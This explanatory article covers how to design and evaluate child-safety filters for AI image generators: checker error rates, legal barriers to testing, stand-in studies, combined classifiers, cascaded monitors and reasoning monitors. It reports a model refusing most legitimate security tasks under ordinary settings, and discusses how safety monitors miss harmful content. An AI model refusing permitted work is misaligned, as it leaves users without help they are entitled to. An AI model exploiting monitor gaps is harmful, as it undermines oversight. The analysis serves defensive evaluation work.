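Some errors have nothing to do with age. The checker flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, which the other two classifiers in the audit passed. In the web collection, it also flagged women more often than men (5.5% against 4.1%) and people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin (5.2% against 1.6%).

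These figures partly quantify the complaint in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the checker produces too many false positives for evaluating images. Schramowski still recommends it as an extra safeguard for sensitive uses, such as those involving children. These positions are compatible because a researcher counting unsafe images needs an accurate total, while a service for children can reasonably accept losing some harmless pictures.

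Leu and colleagues didn't measure false negatives, partly because of the ethical problems with collecting explicit images. *UnsafeBench* (2024) covers both false negatives and false positives, using images that three of its authors labelled by hand. On sexual content, the checker had an F1 score of 0.785. It did better on real photographs (0.833) than on the AI-generated pictures it was built to check (0.727). GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 0.847 overall.

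The checker's F1 score of 0.785 is about the same as the score for flagging every image. According to *KidsNanny*, the sexual category of the benchmark contains 683 unsafe images and 371 safe ones, so a program that flagged them all would score 0.786. The checker could still be much more useful than such a program, because F1 doesn't count safe images that are correctly passed. For example, a recall of 70% and a precision of 89% would produce the same score while wrongly flagging only about 15% of the safe images. The published score doesn't show which combination of recall and precision the checker achieved, and its precision would be far lower in real traffic, where unsafe images are rare.

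The labels are also uncertain. The *UnsafeBench* annotators agreed only moderately across all categories, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A small difference between two classifiers could therefore reflect the annotators' judgement.

The checker scores lower on broader tests. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open red-teaming project, it flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe. Some of those images showed violence or harmful stereotypes, which the checker has no concepts for, so the result is better evidence of its narrow scope than of its skill at detecting nudity. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (March 2026) compared three checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's checker matched the labels on 59.0% of the images, and OpenAI's moderation model, which the paper used for its own study,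 matched them on 89.2%.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the special-care rule, because none reports a run of the checker with the offset removed. The effect on false positives would be easy to measure. Someone could rerun the checker on the 745 safe pictures of children from Leu and colleagues' audit with the offset set to zero, and count how many of the 68 flags disappear. Measuring how many more harmful images the rule catches is much harder, because it requires a test set of sexual images of children.

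## Testing when the harmful examples are illegal to hold

Developers generally may not possess or create sexual images of children, even to test a filter. So they are least able to measure the error that does most to justify the rule, which is letting such an image through. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, the Home Office says that AI companies therefore can't tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

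Live traffic provides a little of the missing test data. When a reviewer confirms an abuse image, the company has to report it, but it can keep the image's two scores, which are only numbers, and use them later to work out what a different threshold would have done. The record is biased, though, because it leaves out every image that the filter missed and nobody reported. It also becomes useless when the company replaces either model, since the new model would have to score the original images.

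### The law in the United States

The US Justice Department defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as any image of sexually explicit conduct that involves someone under 18. Section 2252A of title 18 of the federal code makes it a crime to knowingly possess such material, and the code's definition includes computer-generated images that can't be told apart from pictures of a real child. The section has a defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. This can protect a person who finds an image by accident, but it doesn't cover a team that needs a thousand images to test a filter.

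Companies lawfully hold some of this material because they must keep reported material for a year. They may keep it longer to help reduce or prevent online child exploitation. The law doesn't specify whether testing a commercial filter qualifies as such a use, so a company would need legal advice before trying it.

The legal status of some AI-generated images is disputed, especially drawings and other fictional depictions. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, discusses how far US and British law differ. In Britain, making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM is illegal, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). A company that tests in both countries can't rely on the more permissive rule.

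### The UK's power to authorise testers

On 12 November 2025, the British government proposed letting approved organisations test AI models without committing an offence. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which tracks abuse images online, as possible testers. The bill already contained a narrower power to authorise tests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version also covered extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children.

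The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, and its two sections on testing, 111 and 112, came into force on 29 June. They let the Secretary of State create a defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve. The defence protects only people the Secretary of State has authorised, so section 111 being in force does not by itself protect a developer who starts testing.

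The regulations may set conditions and fees for an authorisation, and make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. The Home Office wanted to leave these details to regulations because AI changes quickly and the conditions would probably be technical.

The wording of section 111 may matter to anyone with a conditional threshold, because the section covers tests of whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it. Testing an image generator's output filter seems to fit, since the filter affects what a user can create. An upload filter on a photo-sharing site creates nothing, so the defence may not cover testing it on abuse images.

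### Why separate tests are not enough

Teams usually test each detector on legal material instead, using ordinary pictures of children for the trigger and explicit pictures of adults for the base classifier. They can also measure the whole rule's false positives directly by running it on harmless pictures of children. To estimate false negatives, they have to assume that each detector works as well on abuse images as on the legal ones.

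The next table shows how much depends on that assumption. Both columns describe the same invented filter and have the same results for every test on legal material.

| | Abuse images resemble the test images | Abuse images are harder |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger's recall on ordinary pictures of children | 98% | 98% |
| Base classifier's recall on explicit pictures of adults, base threshold | 90% | 90% |
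| The same, lowered threshold | 98% | 98% |
| Base classifier's recall on abuse images, base threshold | 90% | 70% |
| The same, lowered threshold | 98% | 85% |
| Trigger's recall on abuse images in the threshold band | 98% | 60% |
| **Abuse images the rule catches** | **97.8%** | **79.0%** |

The rule misses 2.2% of abuse images in one case and 21% in the other, and the team couldn't tell which case is true by testing on more legal pictures. The formula for overall recall is correct in both columns, but the team lacks the numbers to put into it, which are for pictures that contain both a child and sexual content.

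There are good reasons to expect the harder case. A classifier trained on adult bodies may score children's bodies lower, and tests of child detectors are often too easy. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model that answers questions about images detected 99.0% of children. That study didn't count drawings and tested detection only on pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family". On a broader set, a model of the same type detected 88% of children. That set left out 63 of its 10,000 images because people disagreed about whether they showed a child, and those are presumably among the hardest.

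### Harmless combinations

A team can test the two detectors together by replacing the sexual content with something innocent. Stable Diffusion's checker is well suited to this because its concepts are only phrases. A developer could replace the 17 unsafe concepts with "a person wearing glasses", choose a threshold for it, and keep the three special care concepts and the offset of 0.01. Labelled photographs of children and adults, with and without glasses, would show whether the trigger lowers the threshold when it should and whether both detectors fail on the same pictures, such as crowded ones. Repeating the test at different settings would reveal the fault that makes the checker more lenient with pictures of children when someone raises the starting adjustment above 0.01.

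The test can't show whether 0.01 is the right offset for nudity, because scores for glasses will have a different spread from scores for nudity. It also doesn't show how many abuse images the real filter would miss.

For violence, a team can test the real combination instead of a stand-in, because news photographs of injured children and film scenes with child actors are generally legal to hold. The team can then compare the result with what the separate tests predicted. If the prediction is far too optimistic for violence, the team should distrust the one for sexual content too.

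### The "child wearing glasses" study

The most thorough use of a stand-in so far is the December 2025 study by Creţu and colleagues, which tested the filtering of training data rather than thresholds. Some child-safety groups recommend keeping children out of training data that includes adult sexual content, because an image generator can combine things it has only seen separately. The researchers examined whether removing pictures of children would stop a model from producing a forbidden combination. They used a child wearing glasses as the stand-in because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child.

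They trained image generators from scratch on two collections, one of 2.3 million images and one of 34.3 million. For each collection, they trained one model on everything and another on what remained after an automatic child detector removed about 27% of the images. The detector was tuned to miss as few children as possible, but an estimated 9,800 pictures of children stayed in the smaller collection and about 519,000 in the larger one. Paid raters then reported how confident they were that each generated image showed a child wearing glasses.

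| | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success, filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Average apparent age of the child, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age of the child, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |

Needing 12 attempts for a 95% chance means that 22% to 24% of the filtered model's images still showed the combination. Filtering did make the children look much older. The researchers concluded that filtering gives limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers, and none to models whose weights are public.

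Filtering also changed the harmless images the model produced. With the larger collection, the model became worse at drawing playgrounds, and its pictures of women and mothers looked more like paintings than photographs. Mothers looked older with both collections. A standard measure of image quality averages over many subjects, so it barely reflected these effects and changed significantly in only two cases. A detector with fewer false alarms removed some of these side effects but caused new ones with the smaller collection, including fewer playgrounds.

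The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their stand-in, images of children wearing glasses, and that they can't confirm that a model's ability to produce one predicts its ability to produce the other. The stand-in covers only images that contain faces, and the people in them are clothed. Raters sometimes disagreed about whether an image showed a child with glasses. The study also tested filtering alone, whereas a company would normally combine it with other safeguards.

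They add that a few attempts can show that a defence is weak, but even many can't prove that it is strong, because nobody can try every possible approach. The same applies to conditional thresholds. If the rule often misses children with glasses, the team has found a problem, but a good result doesn't show that the rule catches abuse images.

The figures, including the 12 attempts, are no guide to the size of an offset, because filtering changes what a model can draw, while a threshold determines whether a finished picture is released. Repeated attempts still matter for a threshold. If a rule misses 2.2% of harmful images and its misses are independent, at least one of 30 harmful images gets through about 49% of the time. A service therefore needs both a good filter and someone to review accounts with many blocked requests.

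A team that lowers a filter's threshold when a second detector finds children should also count wrongful blocks separately for playgrounds, families and other subjects that often include children.

### Text-only tests

Text tests suit a filter like Sora's because its trigger read the user's request. A team can write harmless requests that mention a child by age, school year or only by implication, match them with requests about adults, and count how often the trigger fires. The team can disconnect the image model first so that no request produces a picture. OpenAI's Sora results don't include this test, which would have been legal and cheap to run.

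A test that uses written requests for abuse images, but no images, may still be unlawful. The UK's testing defence can apply to offences including publishing obscene articles, sending indecent messages and possessing a manual on child abuse, and a person can commit all three with text alone.

Text tests also leave out children who appear in a picture without being mentioned. When Creţu and colleagues gave a language model only the captions of web images, it found 59% of the pictures with children in one collection and 68% in the other.

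### Sending the classifier to the data

The only direct way to measure the false negatives is to have an organisation that holds abuse images lawfully run the test. The developer supplies the filter, the organisation runs it on its own machines, and only the counts come back. Four counts are enough to evaluate a conditional threshold. These are the results that 1,000 images would give in the two cases from the earlier table:

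| | Abuse images resemble the test images | Abuse images are harder |
|---|---|---|
| Above the base threshold | 900 | 700 |
| In the band, trigger fired | 78 | 90 |
| In the band, trigger did not fire | 2 | 60 |
| Below the lowered threshold | 20 | 150 |

The second row shows what the rule adds, the third what a better trigger could add, and the fourth what only a lower threshold or a better base classifier could catch. In the harder case, the developer should work on the base classifier before the trigger. The developer could also choose the offset from real data by asking for the same counts at several thresholds.

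The Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database is one such collection, containing millions of files found in British police investigations. The UK Government factsheet describes using it to scan travellers' devices for known images, but doesn't mention testing companies' classifiers, which would need its own legal basis. Images from police cases may also differ from the ones a generator produces. The IWF might be a better partner for an image generator, since it assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025.

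The developer can't view the images the filter missed, so the organisation's staff would have to describe the failures in general terms, such as "crowded scene" or "face not visible". The developer could then collect legal images with the same features and use them to improve the trigger.

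## When another design works better

A conditional threshold uses only two scores, so it treats an injured child and a child in a vampire costume the same way if both pictures score 0.60 for violence. A model that evaluates the whole item might distinguish them, but it needs more training data or more time. A service can also refuse the sensitive subject altogether, or train its image generator to be less able to produce the forbidden combination.

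### One classifier trained on the combination

OpenAI's moderation model has a category called "sexual/minors", which gives the combination of sexual content and minors its own score. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the 2022 version, which handled only text. OpenAI divided sexual content into four levels, from acceptable medical and educational text to sexual content involving minors. The classifier was a small language model with a separate output layer for each of its eight categories.

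Finding examples was the hard part. Only 0.24% of randomly sampled production text belonged to the category, so a team would have to label about 417,000 random texts to find 1,000. OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next:

1. The model scores a large random sample of traffic.
2. The team picks texts to label: some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model is least certain.
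3. People label these texts, and the team retrains the model and repeats the process.

With active learning, 2.42% of the selected texts belonged to the category, which reduces the labelling needed to find 1,000 examples to about 41,000 texts. But a text that the model scores near zero can enter the training data only through the random selection, so the model is slow to learn about the kinds of abuse it already misses.

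OpenAI also added artificial examples that differ in one element. An early model had classified "black women" as hateful, so the team filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or an object. Markov and colleagues believe the contrast taught the model that neither the group nor the insult is hateful on its own. A child-safety classifier has to learn a similar lesson from harmless texts about children and sexual texts about adults.

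The next table shows how the classifier improved as OpenAI added data. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the base rate.

| Training data | Sexual content involving minors | All sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.59 | 0.70 |
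| Plus 69,000 artificial examples | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled production texts | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The artificial examples helped the rare combination much more than the broad category. But these scores may be rough, because the validation set had about 5,500 texts and, if OpenAI drew them at random, only about 13 belonged to the category for minors. On a separate test set of public data, the classifier scored 0.76 for that category and 0.97 for sexual content in general.

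These results are four years old, and OpenAI has since replaced the model, so they are better evidence about the training method than about the current product. The current product's category for minors still doesn't cover images.

The main advantage of a combined classifier is that it can catch items that the base classifier scores far below the lowered threshold. The team also has only one score to test. But most teams can't lawfully collect the training examples for sexual images of children. The design is more practical for violence involving children, where a team can build a training set from news photographs and film scenes.

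### A cascade with a stronger second model

The best-documented recent cascades screen text for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage monitor for an AI agent that can browse the web and run code. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model classifies whether their content is dangerous.

| Stage | What it has to find | Recall | Precision |
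|---|---|---|---|
| Fast topic classifier | Biology among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The product of the two recalls, 80%, isn't a good estimate of the whole cascade's recall. OpenAI tested the first stage on examples that resembled ordinary traffic, and the second on deliberately hard ones, including attacks that an earlier version had missed. The first stage's recall also covers all biology, and the classifier may be better or worse at recognising the dangerous part.

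OpenAI still used this two-stage design in 2026, but it now reports the stages together. For GPT-5.6, it reports an overall recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on difficult test sets. The system checks both the user's prompt and the model's response. For biology, it caught 87.7% at the prompt and 89.7% at the response. If the two checks had missed conversations independently, about 1.3% would have escaped both, but 5.2% did. For cybersecurity, the expected figure is 5.1% and the actual figure is 19.4%. These comparisons assume that "overall" counts a conversation as caught if either check flagged it. A second check by the same kind of monitor therefore adds much less than one would expect from its recall.

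An outside test gave less favourable results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the largest GPT-5.6 model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones, while the best systems refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. The test covered the chat model's own refusals as well as the monitors. SecureBio used different prompts and a different definition of a refusal, so its 66% doesn't contradict OpenAI's 94.8%, but the gap shows how much a recall figure depends on who chose the test.

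SecureBio later ran the same benchmark on the next model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Refusals of harmful requests rose to 82.9%, but the share of benign requests that the system allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

#### What happens when the first stage misses

A first-stage miss is final in a cascade, whereas a missed trigger under a conditional threshold leaves the base threshold in force.

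This invented example uses the same child detector in both designs. At its ordinary threshold, the base classifier catches 90% of harmful images and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. At the lowered threshold, it catches 98% and wrongly blocks 6%. The cascade's stronger model also catches 98% but wrongly blocks only 2%. The last column is for a cascade in which the base classifier checks everything the detector doesn't flag, using its ordinary threshold.

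| Per 1,000 images of children | Conditional threshold | Cascade alone | Cascade plus base filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful images caught, detector recall 96% | 977 | 941 | 977 |
| Harmful images caught, detector recall 60% | 948 | 588 | 948 |
| Harmless images blocked, detector recall 96% | 58 | 19 | 20 |
| Harmless images blocked, detector recall 60% | 40 | 12 | 16 |

When the detector's recall falls from 96% to 60%, the conditional threshold loses 29 catches and the cascade alone loses 353. Keeping the base filter alongside the cascade prevents almost all of the cascade's loss, and the stronger model still spares most of the harmless pictures. A team that can afford the stronger model should therefore add it to the base filter rather than replace the filter.

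OpenAI's biology system has a similar backstop, because the chat model is itself trained to refuse. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI found that the agent responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from biology experts without help from the monitors.

A first stage can also be very sensitive, because a false alarm only uses computing time and causes a short delay. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the chat model's internal activity as it writes. If they fire, the system pauses the response while another check assesses whether it is harmful. Any one of the first-stage classifiers can send a conversation to the reasoning monitor.

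### A reasoning model that reads the policy

A reasoning model can judge the prompt and the picture together against a content policy. OpenAI's image generators ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, released in April and September 2026, use one as a monitor. A request goes through three checks:

1. The system examines the prompt and can refuse it before generating anything. Images 2.0 used text classifiers for this, and Images 2.5 uses a language model that applies the policy.
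2. The monitor examines the text and any uploaded pictures. Images 2.5 also analyses uploads together with the prompt, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can add up to a harmful edit.
3. The monitor examines the finished image before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 and the two 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, on prompts designed to produce prohibited images. The results don't show how often users see such images in ordinary use.

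| Model | Safe image generated | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, overall or within any category of harm, so the test doesn't establish that Images 2.5 shows fewer unsafe images. The increases in safe images are significant, although OpenAI didn't adjust for multiple comparisons.

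The checks stopped 93.4% of unsafe attempts for Images 2.0, 95.3% for Sunburst and 93.2% for Flare (the blocked share divided by the sum of the last two columns). Flare's checks were thus no better than the older model's. Flare showed slightly fewer unsafe images because it produced fewer to begin with.

The effect of a safer generator is clearer in OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, which used different prompts. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the generated images broke the rules, and the checks caught 96.1% of those. In the mode that reasons before drawing, only 6.7% broke the rules, because OpenAI had trained the model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. The checks caught only 87.5% of the rule-breaking images in this mode, but 99.2% of final outcomes were safe, almost the same as the standard mode's 99.1%.

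The generator helps much less with sexual content. In the September test, more than 80% of the hateful prompts led to a safe image, but only 10% to 15% of the sexual ones did, so the checks had to stop nearly all the rest.

Another AI model graded the images in these tests. In April, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements by a grader using high reasoning effort. This reduces random mistakes but doesn't remove those that the grader and the monitor share. If both misclassify a certain kind of harmful picture as harmless, the test counts it as a safe output.

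The published results for Images 2.5 don't include a false-refusal rate or a threshold for minors, so readers can't tell how many harmless pictures of children the system blocks, or whether it blocks pictures on less evidence when a child appears.

#### Writing the stricter rule in words

Lowering the threshold may change nothing when a reasoning model's scores are nearly all close to zero or one. The designer can instead write a stricter rule for the sensitive subject into the policy, such as "if the person might be under 18, block any sexualised pose". This rule can separate the beach photograph from the suggestive one, which an offset can't do if their scores are equal. But a sentence is harder to adjust slightly than a number, and rewording it can affect cases the designer didn't have in mind.

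OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still uses something similar to a conditional threshold. OpenAI trained the chat model to apply stricter limits to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. It also trained the model to follow a more cautious version of its rules on biology and cybersecurity, which OpenAI can switch on in risky settings. OpenAI switches on the cautious cybersecurity rules for accounts it considers higher risk, and the model then refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. The trigger is still a separate judgement about the user, but it now changes what the model will help with instead of changing a cut-off score.

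Reasoning also takes time. In tests by Creţu and colleagues, the open model LLaVA needed about 0.16 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card. A large language model accessed through a commercial service took about seven seconds to judge just a caption and explain its answer. Checking 40 video frames one after another would take about six seconds at the first speed and almost five minutes at the second.

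A reasoning model can give a user or an auditor a written explanation of its decision, which is more informative than a similarity of 0.185 to "nude". But the explanation may be wrong about what caused the decision, so an auditor should test it by changing the detail it cites and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Refusing the subject altogether

Refusing every request that sets off the trigger detector is the simplest design, since it requires no other detector. OpenAI did this in the first Sora for uploads showing minors. Refusal also blocks all harmless uses of such pictures.

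This example uses a million harmless images, 5% showing real children and the rest real adults. The base classifier is the one from the previous example, and the trigger has the error rates of Sora's under-18 classifier. Compared with the base filter alone, a conditional threshold would wrongly block about 3,700 more images. Refusing everything the trigger flags would wrongly block about 73,000 more than the base filter alone, roughly 20 times as many, and around a third of those would be pictures of adults.

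In return, refusal would cut the share of harmful images of children that get through from 2.2% to 0.2%, if the detectors work as well on abuse images as they did in tests. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, refusal is worthwhile only if at least about a third of all pictures of children are harmful, even without counting the blocked pictures of adults. The case for refusal is much stronger if the base classifier performs badly on abuse images, because refusal doesn't depend on its score.

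Broad refusals can block people with a good reason to ask. Security workers, for example, sometimes need to write a small attack to prove that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under the settings for verified security workers. An image service could likewise make exceptions for customers with a legitimate need, such as a children's clothing company, but it would have to verify them and watch for misuse of their accounts.

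### Separating the parts in the training data

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidance from a child-safety organisation, asks developers of open models to do their best to keep images of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content, since a model can combine the two. For models that make people look younger, Thorn advises leaving out the adult sexual content. It expects this separation to significantly reduce both deliberate misuse and the abusive images a model might produce from an innocent prompt.

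The developer has to choose which part to remove. Creţu and colleagues removed children in their experiments because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". About 7% of the images in the smaller collection showed children, but the filter still discarded 27%, so roughly three out of four discarded images showed no child. Filtering the larger collection took eight powerful graphics cards nine days. Harmless users then got a model that was worse at subjects such as playgrounds.

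Removing sexual content from the training data seems better for a general service that already bans such images, since its users lose little that they were allowed to make. But it isn't a complete solution. According to Creţu and colleagues, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images with high scores for explicit content, but other researchers later found that the model could still produce explicit pictures. More drastic filtering worked for an earlier team, which removed people from its training data and could no longer get the model to draw any, but few customers want an image generator that can't draw people.

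Thorn recommends separation for open models, but Creţu and colleagues found that it gave no protection there, because anyone who has the model's weights can train it further and restore what the developer removed. The argument for Thorn's advice is that a user can also delete an open model's output filter, as with Stable Diffusion's checker, and restoring a missing ability at least takes some extra work. For a model on a company's own servers, separation is a useful addition to an output filter but a poor replacement for one. It doesn't help a platform that has to judge photographs uploaded by its users.

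### Choosing between the designs

The table compares the designs on the points that usually decide the choice.

| Design | Accuracy | Data needed | Speed | Explaining a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional threshold | Limited by two separate scores | Labelled sample from the threshold band | Two fast models | Easy: which threshold the item crossed | Easy: rerun with an offset of zero |
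| Combined classifier | Good with enough examples | Many examples of the combination | One fast model | Hard: one score covers everything | Easy: one set of error rates |
| Cascade | Limited by first-stage misses | Test data for both stages | Slow only for flagged items | Depends on the second model | Requires a sample of unflagged items |
| Reasoning model | Can use context | A written policy and a test set | Slowest | Readable, but possibly misleading | Repeat after each change to model or policy |
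| Refusal | Limited by the trigger | Test data for the trigger | One fast model | Very easy | Easy |
| Separated training data | Weak alone | A detector for the whole training set | No delay for users | No individual decisions to explain | Hard: requires training a second model to compare |

A team can usually settle the choice by asking these questions in order:

1. **Would users lose much if the service refused the subject?** If not, refuse it, at least for the riskiest feature.
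2. **Can the team lawfully get thousands of labelled examples of the combination?** If so, train a combined classifier. This is more realistic for text and violence than for sexual images of children.
3. **Is there time for a slower model on some items?** If so, use a cascade and keep the base filter for everything the first stage doesn't flag. If there is time to check every item, the reasoning model can examine them all.
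4. **Are the classifiers fixed, the examples few and the time limit tight?** Then a lowered threshold is still the sensible choice, provided the base classifier's scores are spread out enough for an offset to matter.

A live video filter is an example of the last case. At 30 frames per second, it has about 33 milliseconds for each frame if it checks them one at a time, which is too little for LLaVA at the speed Creţu and colleagues measured. A team that bought its violence classifier from another company and can't retrain it can still add a child detector and choose an offset from a few hundred labelled frames.

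The lowered threshold can also be a first step towards a better design. When reviewers label items from the threshold band to check the offset, they collect the borderline examples that a combined classifier would need. OpenAI collected similar examples by selecting texts with scores near 0.5. The team should also add some random items from outside the band, or the new classifier will learn little about the harmful ones that the old rule missed.
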